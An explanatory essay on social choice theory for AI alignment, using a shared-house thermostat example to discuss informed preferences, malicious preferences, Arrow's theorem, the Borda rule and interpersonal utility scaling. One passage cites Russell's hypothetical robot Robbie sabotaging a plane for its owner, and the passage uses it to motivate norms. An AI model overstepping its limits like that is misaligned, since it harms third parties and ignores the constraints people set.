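John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist who defended utilitarianism, wanted to count what he called true preferences. These are the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a good state of mind for choosing. Suppose Chloe wants a cool house only because she wrongly believes that warm rooms cause infections. If learning the truth would give her the same utilities as Ana, all three housemates would agree, and the warm option would win at any positive w. Counting true preferences would then settle the dispute without anyone having to choose a weight.

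That makes the measure powerful and rather dangerous. A builder convinced that Chloe is misinformed can overrule her while claiming to serve her. The system needs to know what she believes, what is true and how she would react to learning the truth, and she may be the only person who can check the last. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe methods that account for mistaken beliefs when inferring what someone wants. They regard informed preferences as a partial solution.

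Taking the definition literally creates a further problem. A Chloe who knew everything would not want a map, but the actual Chloe is lost and needs one. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this in the 1980s by asking what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. Even this version doesn't help much when someone's values change without any error on her part, as they can when she takes up an art form in order to learn to appreciate it. One could add up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, but then the problem of w arises within a single person, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the different selves need weights.

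### Happiness and capabilities

Bentham would have measured pleasure and pain directly. A modern version of his approach prompts people at intervals to report how they feel, and adds up the reports. Researchers can then find cases in which people choose what feels worse. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had volunteers put one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers kept the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then for 30 seconds more while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial added to the pain of the shorter one, yet most volunteers picked it when asked which trial they would rather repeat. They apparently remembered how it ended better than how long it lasted. A system that minimises pain would give them the shorter trial, and one that follows their choices would give them the longer one.

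Reports of how people feel can mislead too, because people adapt to deprivation. Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, whom Sen considered the more deprived group. The widows had apparently learned to expect little. Better information would not necessarily have changed this, since a person can stop wanting something she knows she lacks.

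Sen therefore proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. Measuring capabilities requires facts about health, schooling, mobility and legal rights, so the widows' low expectations would not hide their situation. However, somebody has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten, while Sen preferred to leave the list to public discussion. Capability measures can also miss suffering in people whose circumstances are good, the reverse of the widows' case. A woman with good health, money and plenty of friends may be severely depressed and have no interest in the additional options that a system keeps providing.

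### Preferences about other people's lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness, hoping that she recovers, and never hearing of her again. If she recovers, his hope comes true, but it is odd to say that this makes his life better. Counting such hopes also gives extra weight to popular people. If Ana and Ben both wanted Chloe to be comfortable, her comfort would count three times, once for her and once for each of them.

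Unkind preferences cause more trouble. Suppose most of Ben's utility comes from Chloe's discomfort. He is equally comfortable in a warm house and a mild one, and his enjoyment of her discomfort makes up the rest of his usual utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.

| | x (warm) | y (mild) | z (cool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben, from his own comfort | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ben, from Chloe's discomfort | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
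| Chloe | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | **2** | 1.7 | 1 |
| Total without Ben's malice | 1.2 | **1.3** | 1 |

With equal weights, the system heats the house if it counts Ben's malice and keeps it mild if it doesn't. Mild still has the higher total, 2.1 to 2, if we rescale Ben's remaining utilities to run from 0 to 1. If malice counts, the victim's loss can outweigh it only when she has few enemies. Two people with Ben's feelings would together gain 1.6 from moving Chloe from a cool house to a warm one, while she would lose 1.

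Harsanyi argued for excluding preferences based on malice, sadism, envy or resentment. In his view, utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Someone with hostile preferences remains a member of the moral community, and their other preferences still count.

The usual objection to excluding malicious preferences is that it brings in a moral judgement from outside. Harsanyi also held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for him, and nothing in Ben's preferences marks some of them as inadmissible. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that giving everyone equal weight also requires a moral judgement, as Robbins admitted. That seems a fair reply, but someone must still decide which preferences are malicious. A majority that wants to stop a minority from practising its religion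 will probably call its motive moral concern. Harsanyi later proposed leaving out all preferences about how other people are treated, kind or unkind. This avoids judging motives, but it also ignores a parent's wishes for her child.

The exclusion also needs information that ordinary choices may not supply. Ben's choices among the three options would look the same if he simply liked warmth. The system could learn more by watching him while Chloe is away, when he would no longer care whether the house was warm or mild. Even then it would not know his reason. He might be cruel, or he might think it unfair that Chloe gets her way when she never pays her share of the heating bill.

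### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to building alignment on preferences because a preference is a thin concept, one that ranks one option above another without including the reasons. They think people construct preferences as they decide, by evaluating the options against different standards, such as health, beauty or honesty, trading the standards off if they can, and then choosing. A machine that learns only the final ranking has little basis for predicting what the person would endorse in a new situation.

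"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" accepts reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to trade quality against price. For an assistant that works across someone's whole life, it proposes norms suited to the assistant's role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. There would be many systems with different norms, instead of a single system pursuing the combined preferences of humanity. Russell's example of the robot Robbie, who delayed a plane for Harriet's sake, shows the appeal of this approach. An ordinary norm against sabotage would have stopped him without his having to compare Harriet's anniversary with the passengers' inconvenience.

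Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reached a similar view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They would align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, and they reject two common targets: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system's conduct to those parties, who may disagree about what is valuable. On this approach, a claim is something a person can defend to others. Ben could defend a complaint about the heating bill but would have trouble defending his enjoyment of Chloe's discomfort, so the approach reaches Harsanyi's conclusion without subtracting anything from a total.

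A preference theorist can reply that preferences, as Russell defines them, already cover everything a person cares about, including promises and fairness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a standard reward function adds up rewards moment by moment, so it can't express the value of keeping a promise unless its description of the present includes the fact that someone made one. But they acknowledge that a utility function over whole histories can express this, so this objection applies to standard reward functions, not to preferences in general. Their argument from incomplete preferences is stronger, because no single utility function can represent someone who can't rank two options.

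Norms also rely on preferences to some extent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped, so an assistant that follows a norm of helpfulness still has to find out what Harriet wants.

The most troublesome reply is that people who disagree about the temperature may also disagree about norms. Ana and Ben could propose majority rule, which gives them a warm house every day, while Chloe proposes taking turns. Choosing between these norms is another problem of combining preferences. Defenders of agreement can say that people often accept a procedure even when they dislike some of its results, especially if they don't know which side they will be on. That is plausible for a norm covering thousands of future decisions, but the three housemates already know who likes what. The result may then depend on what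 happens if they fail to agree. If the heating stays off until they do, Chloe gets her favourite option by refusing every proposal.

Harsanyi combined the two approaches by favouring the rules that would produce the most welfare if everyone followed them. An AI system could then obey norms from day to day, while its designers used people's preferences to choose the norms. The designers who wrote Robbie's rules, rather than Robbie, would have to weigh Harriet's interests against the passengers'.

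## Combining people's rankings when nothing else is known

A builder may settle what counts as Chloe's interest and still be unable to measure how strong it is. Suppose the heating system has only each housemate's ranking of the options. Ana and Ben rank warm above mild above cool, and Chloe ranks them in reverse. The obvious method is to hold a majority vote on each pair of options. Ana and Ben win every vote two to one, so the group's ranking matches theirs. This method fails with some other sets of rankings.

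### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose Ben comes to like mild best and warm least, while Chloe now likes mild least.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x (warm) | y (mild) | z (cool) |
| Ben | y | z | x |
| Chloe | z | x | y |

Ana and Chloe prefer x to y, Ana and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Chloe prefer z to x. Whichever temperature the system picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

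If the system holds two votes in a row, the order of the votes determines the result. If the first vote is between x and y, x wins and then loses to z. If the first vote is between y and z, the final winner is x, and if it is between z and x, the final winner is y.

The cycle depends on Chloe liking both warm and cool better than mild, which is a little odd. In 1948 Duncan Black studied options that lie along a line, such as temperatures, where each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. He showed that with an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Black's result might be enough for a thermostat, but a general assistant's possible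 answers differ in many ways at once and seldom fit on one line.

### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had mostly examined voting rules one at a time. Arrow instead listed what a good rule should do and asked which rules do it. The rule takes one ranking from each person, possibly with ties. Three people and three options already allow 2,197 combinations of rankings. Arrow's conditions, in their modern form, are:

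- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

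Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the ordering condition, and a rule that copies Ana's ranking fails only the condition against dictators.

Geanakoplos (2005) shows in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem* that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. His first proof goes as follows when there are three options.

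1. If everyone puts y either first or last, the group must also put it first or last. Suppose instead that the group puts x at least level with y, and y at least level with z. Now let everyone move z above x. They can do this without moving either option past y, because y is at one end of every list. By independence, the group still puts x at least level with y and y at least level with z, so it puts x at least level with z. But everyone now prefers z to x, so unanimity requires the opposite.
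2. Start with y last on every list, which makes it last for the group. Then move it to first place on one list after another. By the end it is first for the group. By step 1 it is never in the middle, so it must jump from last to first when one particular person moves it. Call her Dora.
3. Let Dora rank x first, y second and z third. Everyone who moved y before her still has it first, everyone after her still has it last, and all of them may rank x against z as they like. Each person now ranks x against y as they did just before Dora's move, when y was last for the group, so the group prefers x to y. Each person ranks y against z as they did just after her move, when y was first, so the group prefers y to z. The group must therefore prefer x to z, even if everyone except Dora disagrees. By independence, this holds wherever y stands on the lists. The same argument works with x and z exchanged,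 so Dora alone decides between them.
4. Repeat the argument with z in the role of y, and somebody alone decides between x and y. That person must be Dora, because in step 2 her move changed the group's ranking of those two. Putting x in the role of y shows that she also decides between y and z.

Anyone who wants a rule has to give up at least one condition. Relaxing the ordering condition helps little. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, every rule that meets the other conditions lets some set of people impose whatever they all agree on and lets each of them veto a change. Unanimity and the ban on dictators are hard to give up, so the independence condition is the natural one to drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks on how little anyone has said to justify independence.

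Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He thought the officials should cross that name off every list and work with what remains. But nobody's preferences change in this example, whereas independence involves comparing two situations in which people's preferences differ. He also argued that nobody can observe preferences among options that society can't have, but that doesn't justify ignoring people's views of a third option that is available.

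A better reason is that independence prevents spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35 per cent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio, and 25 per cent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump. If only first choices count, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. Kasich would have won if Rubio's supporters had put Kasich first. Under a rule that satisfies independence, where voters rank Rubio can't affect whether Trump or Kasich comes out ahead of the other.

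### The Borda rule and near-copies

The best-known rule that gives up independence is the Borda rule. Each person's list gives an option one point for every option below it, and the option with the most points wins. Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons can reproduce the Borda ranking. In the shared house, x gets 2 points each from Ana and Ben and none from Chloe, for a total of 4. Option y gets 1 point from each person, for a total of 3, and z gets 2 points from Chloe alone. Option x wins, so the system heats the house.

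Now suppose the system can also deliver the mild temperature with a slightly noisier fan (y′) or an even noisier one (y″). All three housemates rank y′ just below y, and y″ just below y′.

| | x | y | y′ | y″ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | 8 | **9** | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The mild house now beats the warm one by 9 to 8, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y and nobody wants a noisy fan. The result changed because Chloe ranks both copies between y and x, which increases the lead she gives y from one point to three. With only one copy, x and y would have tied at 6.

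Strictly speaking, independence compares two sets of rankings of the same options, so both fans should be there from the start. If everyone ranks the fans last, x beats y by 10 to 9. If everyone then moves the fans up to just below y, the totals become those in the table. The group's ranking of x and y has reversed although no individual has changed how they rank the two, which violates independence.

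Under other rules, near-copies can also hurt an option. When only first choices count, similar candidates take votes from each other. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer against a girl when he was twelve and nominating her best friend as well. He won with 13 votes to their 12 and 11. Under the Borda rule, Tideman points out, a candidate instead gains on the others if someone enters whom every voter ranks immediately below her.

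Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, argues that adding enough well-chosen bad options can make any option the Borda winner, unless everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Whoever writes the list of options could therefore steer the result without adding anything that people want. This is a practical problem for an AI system that generates its own candidate answers, many of them slight variants of one another.

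### Rankings as evidence of how strongly people feel

Despite this weakness, there is a serious argument that a sensible rule must violate independence. Pearce imagines an observer who wishes people well and has to rank the options for them, but knows only their rankings. She cares about what each option would be like for each person. The rankings give her clues about this, but the same rankings fit many possibilities. For example, Chloe may find a warm house slightly annoying or unbearable, and her ranking could be the same either way.

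Before any rankings arrive, the observer lists every possibility she can think of. Each one, called a state, describes what every option would be like for everybody. From standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, Pearce derives that she acts as if she gave each option a a number u(a, s) in each state s. This number reflects both how good she thinks the option would be in that state and how much weight she gives the state. When the rankings arrive, she discards the states that don't fit them and adds up the numbers in the rest:

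V(a) = sum of u(a, s) over all states s that fit the rankings

She then uses V to rank the options. Pearce's one assumption about her sympathy is that if everyone prefers x to y in some state, she would rather they had x in that state. The remaining step is to check whether her way of ranking options meets Arrow's conditions.

She starts by treating every combination of rankings as possible, so she has an answer for each. Her answers come from comparing numbers, so they can't form a cycle. If everyone ranks x above y, then x has the higher number in every remaining state and so in the total, which gives unanimity. Suppose somebody numbers the people at random before she sees their rankings, so that she has no reason to treat them differently. Then she can't make one person a dictator without making everyone a dictator. She meets four of Arrow's conditions, so by his theorem she must violate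 the fifth.

Pearce concludes that independence is a sign of irrationality in such an observer, since it would make her throw away information she needs. He reads Arrow's theorem as being about the value of information. Donald Saari had reached the same interpretation in 1995 using geometry.

This also gives Pearce an answer to the case of the dead candidate. A candidate who can no longer take office can still be a useful point of comparison, so an observer who knows how voters ranked her against the others should keep using that information. In the house example, a broken cooler would rule out option z, but Chloe's ranking of z would still suggest the same things about her.

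In Pearce's example of the five children, four would gain one toy each and the fifth would die. In another version, he changes only what the children report feeling. Four barely care and want to go back to playing, while the fifth says that x would plunge her into a deep crisis. Neither version tests independence, because each has only two options and so no third one to ignore. To test it, suppose the children rank six arrangements. Four children put x just above y, while the fifth puts y first and x last. The rankings alone are now some evidence that the fifth child has more at stake. The Borda rule ranks y above x, because her list gives y a lead of five points and the other four lists together give x a lead of four.

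### From evidence to points

Pearce's argument leads to the Borda rule in particular only if the observer has definite beliefs about how utilities relate to ranks. Suppose she believes that each person's utilities for the three options are independent random draws, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four pieces of equal average length, so a person's best option has an average utility of 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the worst 1/4.

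| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ben | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chloe | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Expected total | **1.75** | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Borda points | **4** | 3 | 2 |

Each step up a person's list adds 1/4 to an option's expected total and one point to its Borda score, so the two rank the options alike. With m options, each step adds 1/(m + 1) to the expected total, and the same reasoning applies. An observer with these beliefs who wants the highest expected total will therefore follow the Borda rule.

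The equal steps come entirely from her beliefs. Suppose she thinks instead that most people can live with their second choice and dread only their last. If we set the utility of everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0, and call the expected utility of the middle one m, the totals are 2 for warm, 3m for mild and 1 for cool. The mild house wins if m is above 2/3. If m is 0, only first choices matter. She can't learn the right value of m from rankings, so she needs other data, such as choices between lotteries from a sample of similar people.

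She also needs to know, or assume, how different people's scales compare. She gave each person equal weight by drawing everyone's utilities from the same range. If she drew Chloe's from 0 to 3 instead, the expected totals would be 2.25 for warm, 2.5 for mild and 2.75 for cool. Pearce is right that his general argument doesn't require the observer to believe that different people's utilities are comparable, but she still has to decide when a gain to Chloe outweighs a loss to Ana, and she does this when she chooses the numbers u(a, s). In 1953, Clifford Hildreth made the related argument against Arrow that any rule without a dictator already settles conflicts between people, so an objection to comparing them would count against every such rule, whether or not it satisfies independence.

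Sen doubted whether gaps in a ranking reveal much about strength of feeling. A person may rank many options between two that they value almost equally, or none between two that they value very differently. But he allowed that the gaps might indicate something when information is scarce. Pearce replies that the information that independence excludes is always useful. Arrow's theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that a third option must affect the observer's ranking of two others in at least one case. It doesn't show that this happens in every case, or in which direction.

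An example that the economist Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce shows how much the direction matters. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon proposes to cut it in half. The first would rather let the other have the baby than see it cut. The second would rather see it cut than let the first have it. Solomon gives it to the first. If their attitudes to cutting were exchanged, he would give it to the second, although each woman would still prefer getting the baby to losing it to the other. So Solomon violates independence, and for a good reason, because he treats the second woman's ranking as evidence that she isn't the mother. The Borda rule would award the baby to the wrong woman, by 3 points to 2. The second woman ranks cutting the baby between having it and losing it, and using Borda points means treating this as evidence that she cares more.

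The noisy fans are an example of what Sen had in mind. The observer knows that y, y′ and y″ are almost the same, so hearing that Chloe prefers all three to a warm house tells her hardly more than hearing that Chloe prefers one. Her estimates stay close to 1.75 for warm and 1.5 for mild, and she leaves the heating on. If she instead treated all five options as independent draws, the expected utilities by rank would be 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and mild would beat warm by 2 to about 1.83. The copies mislead a system that counts ranks mechanically, but a well-informed observer can ignore them and still accept Pearce's argument.

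Nehring proposes a fix that needs no such knowledge. The Borda rule is equivalent to adding up an option's majority margins against every other option, counting each comparison equally. In his version, each comparison is weighted by the number of people who rank the other option first. In the house, comparisons with warm count twice, comparisons with cool count once, and comparisons with the mild options don't count. Warm beats cool by one person, so it scores 1. Mild loses to warm by one person and beats cool by one, so it scores −2 + 1 = −1. The noisy fans can't change either score, because nobody ranks them first. Nehring doesn't claim that these weights are ideal. A new option that some people ranked first would still affect the result.

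### A weaker form of independence

Maskin asks how much of independence can be kept if rankings may be used as evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another. He assumes that an outsider can't tell in advance which options people will care about, so that any pattern of utilities is as likely as the same pattern with the options exchanged. Suppose a person's three utilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, in some order. If z lies between x and y in her ranking, then x and y differ by 0.7. If it doesn't, they differ by 0.4 or 0.3. The same holds for any three different numbers, so on average the difference between x and y is larger when a third option lies between them. Maskin shows that this is the only such inference the outsider can draw without knowing more. The outsider can't tell, for example, whether the difference is larger when z is above both x and y or when it is below both.

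This leads to a modified condition, under which the group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks the two and how many options each person places between them. In Maskin's example, 45 of 100 people rank x above z above y, and the other 55 rank y above x above z. By Borda points, x beats y by 145 to 110. If the 45 move z to the bottom of their lists, y beats x by 155 to 145. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal, but the modified condition permits it because z no longer separates x from y for those 45 people.

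The modified condition still rules out the spoiler in the Republican example. Rubio's supporters rank him above both Kasich and Trump, and moving him below both would not change the number of candidates between those two. But the condition does not stop near-copies from affecting the result, since the noisy fans fall between y and x on Chloe's list.

Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only rule that meets the modified condition together with these others:

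- It gives a ranking for every combination of individual rankings.
- It treats all people alike, so exchanging two people's lists changes nothing.
- It treats all options alike.
- If an option rises against another on some people's lists, it doesn't fall against it in the group's ranking, and the rise breaks any tie.
- If separate groups all arrive at the same ranking without ties, the option at the top of it also comes first when they vote together.
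- Small changes in the share of people who hold each ranking can't reverse the result without passing through a tie.

He proves this for a population so large that each person is a negligible part of it. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by replacing the last condition with one suited to them.

The condition about separate groups is needed to single out the Borda rule. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules for three options that satisfy the modified condition and treat all people equally and all options equally, yet differ from the Borda rule. Maskin reproduces one that meets all his conditions except the one about separate groups. Suppose that out of ten people, four rank x two places above y, four rank y one place above x, and two rank y two places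 above x. Under the Borda rule, x and y tie, because each leads by eight points among the people who prefer it. Gendler's rule puts x ahead.

None of Maskin's conditions mentions comparing one person's utility with another's. Yet under the Borda rule, one person who puts x two places above y exactly offsets two people who put y one place above x. Much of this implicit comparison comes from the condition that people be treated alike. A Borda rule that multiplied Chloe's points by a weight w would meet every other condition on the list. In the original house, it would give 4 points to warm, 2 + w to mild and 2w to cool, so warm would win if w were below 2 and cool if it were above. Mild could at best tie with the other two, at w = 2. With the housemates' actual utilities in place of points, mild wins at every weight between 1.6 and 2.4, because Ana's and Ben's utilities for it are a little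 more than halfway from their worst option to their best, which can't be inferred from their rankings.

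## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

The heating system could infer each housemate's cardinal utilities from their choices between lotteries, but not w. Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utilities don't offer a way around Arrow's theorem, even though they contain much more information than rankings. If a rule has to give the same answer whenever people would make the same choices, using information about their attitudes to lotteries doesn't help it meet Arrow's conditions.

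List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, explains that many utility functions describe the same choices, so a statement about utilities is meaningful only if it holds for all of them. "Chloe's step from warm to mild is as large as her step from mild to cool" passes this test because it stays true if we triple her utilities or add 10 to them. "Chloe gains as much from a switch from warm to cool as Ana loses" does not, because tripling only Chloe's utilities can make it false. This is why tripling them changed the system's choice from warm to cool without changing any of her own choices.

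We might be able to supply the missing information by comparing one person's gain with another's loss, comparing how well off two people are, or saying who is above and who is below some neutral level. According to List, any one of these is enough to satisfy Arrow's conditions, provided the group's ranking of two options may depend on people's utilities for them and not only on how each person orders them. Adding up utilities requires comparing gains and losses, while a rule that favours whoever is worst off requires comparing how well off people are.

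### From each person's worst option to their best

The original table put each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for adding utilities on this scale. This scale makes w equal to 1, so the system heats the house.

Its appeal is that nobody gets more influence by having bigger numbers. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, also derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, mainly by allowing the group's ranking to respond to how strongly people feel. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who chooses consistently between lotteries and respects unanimity. At what rate would she trade Ana's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst against Chloe's? They show that the rate must be one for one under three conditions:

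- The rate depends on Ana's and Chloe's preferences but not on Ben's.
- It stays the same if people only revise their opinion of an option that all of them consider equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- The planner treats everyone alike.

The condition about Ben prevents the planner from giving Chloe extra weight for being in a minority. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover the shared house. Börgers and Choo present the result as a description of how the planner behaves, not as advice, so a builder would still need a reason to imitate the planner.

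The main weakness of this method is that the scale depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds f, an unheated house in January. On the original scale, f is worth −1 to Ana and Ben and 0.4 to Chloe. All three prefer a mild house to f, so nobody would suggest it. But f is now the worst option for Ana and Ben, and setting it to 0 shrinks the gaps between their other utilities.

| | x (warm) | y (mild) | z (cool) | f (unheated) |
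|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, rescaled | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben, rescaled | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | 2 | **2.1** | 2 | 0.4 |

The extra option has doubled Chloe's weight relative to the others, and the system now chooses mild. If Ana and Ben disliked an unheated house even more, at −2, Chloe's weight would triple instead of doubling and the system would choose cool, so their stronger dislike of the cold would give them a colder house.

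*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes narrow scaling, which rescales utilities for each decision, from broad scaling, which uses all the decisions a person might face. Narrow scaling can produce cyclic group preferences. With only two options, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding utilities is the same as taking a majority vote. The group can then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in Condorcet's cycle. Narrow scaling also ignores how much each person has at stake. If Ana slightly prefers the smell of one of two washing powders and Chloe is allergic to it, their preferences count equally.

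Broad scaling avoids both problems, but it requires a probability for every set of options that might come up. The paper concedes that this is hard to use in practice but says its aim is a standard of correctness, not a procedure, whereas an engineer needs both.

### Equal spread

Range scaling sets each person's scale from 0 to 1 using only their worst and best options. Suppose there are a hundred options. Dee finds half of them fine and half of them awful, and draws no further distinctions. Eli has one dream option and one nightmare, and rates the other 98 close to 0.5. Choosing a fine option over an awful one raises Dee's utility by a full unit, while nearly every choice changes Eli's by almost nothing, so Eli will lose most of their disagreements.

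The same paper makes this objection with moral theories in place of people. Someone might be 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad an outcome can be, and 1 per cent confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Range scaling makes a lie as bad on the second view as ten billion lives of agony on the first, so she would have to tell a murderer at the door where her family is hiding.

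The proposed remedy is to divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. This would multiply Eli's influence relative to Dee's by about seven. In the house it changes almost nothing, and warm still wins. We can treat Ana's utilities as a point in space, (1, 0.6, 0). Someone who didn't care about the temperature would have three equal coordinates and no influence. The nearest such point to Ana's is about (0.53, 0.53, 0.53), which is 0.712 away. Chloe's point, (0, 0.5, 1), is 0.707 from the nearest point of indifference. Multiplying Chloe's utilities by about 1.007 makes the two distances equal.

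This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal spread gives everyone what the paper calls an equal say. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, we get range scaling again. Another argument starts from voting power. If a little extra weight on a person's preferences should be equally likely to tip a decision whoever she is, the right scale uses the average difference in her utility between pairs of options. If we also count how much she gains when the decision tips, we get equal spread. The paper tentatively prefers equal spread because both arguments, in the forms it considers most natural, lead to that scale.

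Equal spread also makes the choice depend on which options are listed. If we add the unheated house to the list, at −1 for Ana and Ben, w rises to about 2.1 and the system chooses mild. Choosing another scale won't fix this completely. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any such scaling that respects unanimity and has no dictator violates independence, and people can manipulate it by lying about their preferences.

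Giving everyone an equal say is a sensible aim if there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, or if we want to stop one person with extreme preferences from deciding everything. It is much less convincing as a way to measure how strong preferences are, because it would give Chloe's preferences about the same spread as Ana's even if heat made Chloe seriously ill.

### Counting noticeable differences

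In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as equal for everyone. This unit doesn't depend on the list of options. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) turn the proposal into a theory of choice in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. They start from the psychologist Ernst Weber's finding that people can tell two weights apart only if the difference exceeds a threshold, which grows in proportion to the weight.

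Preferences have thresholds. In an example by Duncan Luce, someone who likes sugar in her coffee can't tell a cup with no sugar from a cup with one grain, or one grain from two. She is indifferent at every step but not between no sugar and a spoonful. We can describe her preferences with a utility function u and a threshold δ. She prefers a to b only if u(a) − u(b) is greater than δ. If we triple her utilities, δ triples as well, so the number of thresholds between two options stays the same.

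To find Chloe's threshold, an experimenter could vary the temperature by small amounts and look for the smallest change at which she picks the cooler room three times in four. Suppose Chloe distinguishes 30 steps between her worst and best options, and Ana and Ben distinguish 10 each, so w is 3. Warm is worth 10 steps each to Ana and Ben and none to Chloe, for a total of 20. Mild is worth 6 + 6 + 15 = 27 and cool is worth 30, so the system cools the house.

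Argenziano and Gilboa prove that these weights follow from a condition they consider very weak. When only one person's share changes, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does. Society has its own threshold, and the condition makes society exactly as sensitive as that person. If Ana's share improves by one of her steps, the social total must therefore rise by one of society's steps. The same holds for Chloe, so her steps and Ana's count equally. The condition is stronger than it looks, because it rules out the view that a barely noticeable gain matters more for one person than for another.

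Yew-Kwang Ng connected limited perception with utilitarianism in *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975). *An argument for utilitarianism* (Ng and Singer, 1990) defends a version that starts from the principle that x is better than y if at least half the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x. Ng and Singer argue that society should be indifferent to a change in which half the population gains an amount slightly too small to notice and the other half loses an amount slightly too small to notice. By linking many such exchanges, they conclude that society should add utilities without extra weights.

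Counting noticeable differences matches some ordinary judgements. In one of Argenziano and Gilboa's examples, Jim uses a wheelchair, Bob walks, and there is one reserved parking space. Climbing two steps makes no noticeable difference to Bob, but it does to Jim, so Jim should have the space.

In another of Argenziano and Gilboa's examples, a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one are to be given to a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur notices many steps in quality between the bottles and the layperson notices few, so the method gives the connoisseur the better one. This seems unfair, since she probably developed her palate by drinking good wine. They answer that their model covers only one period, and that a model with more periods might favour giving the layperson a chance to learn.

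People can notice a difference without caring much about it. Chloe may have very sensitive skin and always pick the cooler room, yet hardly mind if she doesn't get it. The usual formula for fitting reward models similarly bases the gap between two options' scores on how consistently a person chooses between them. If someone picks A over B three times in four, the gap is about 1.1, however much they care. If developers fitted a separate model to each person this way, the scores of people who chose more consistently would span a wider range.

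Argenziano and Gilboa state in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), a later version of their paper, that data on consumers' choices are enough to make utilities comparable. We could use such data to learn how many steps each person distinguishes, but not to establish that Chloe's step should count the same as Ana's.

### Being someone else

Arrow kept comparisons between people out of his theorem, but in 1963 he discussed a way of making them, which he called extended sympathy. In this approach, a judge asks whether it would be better to be Chloe in a warm house, with Chloe's tastes, or Ana in a cool house, with Ana's. Harsanyi had proposed something similar using lotteries. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) describes Harsanyi's judge as ranking possible lives by imagining herself as the people who would live them. Harsanyi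 supposed that all judges would reach the same ranking.

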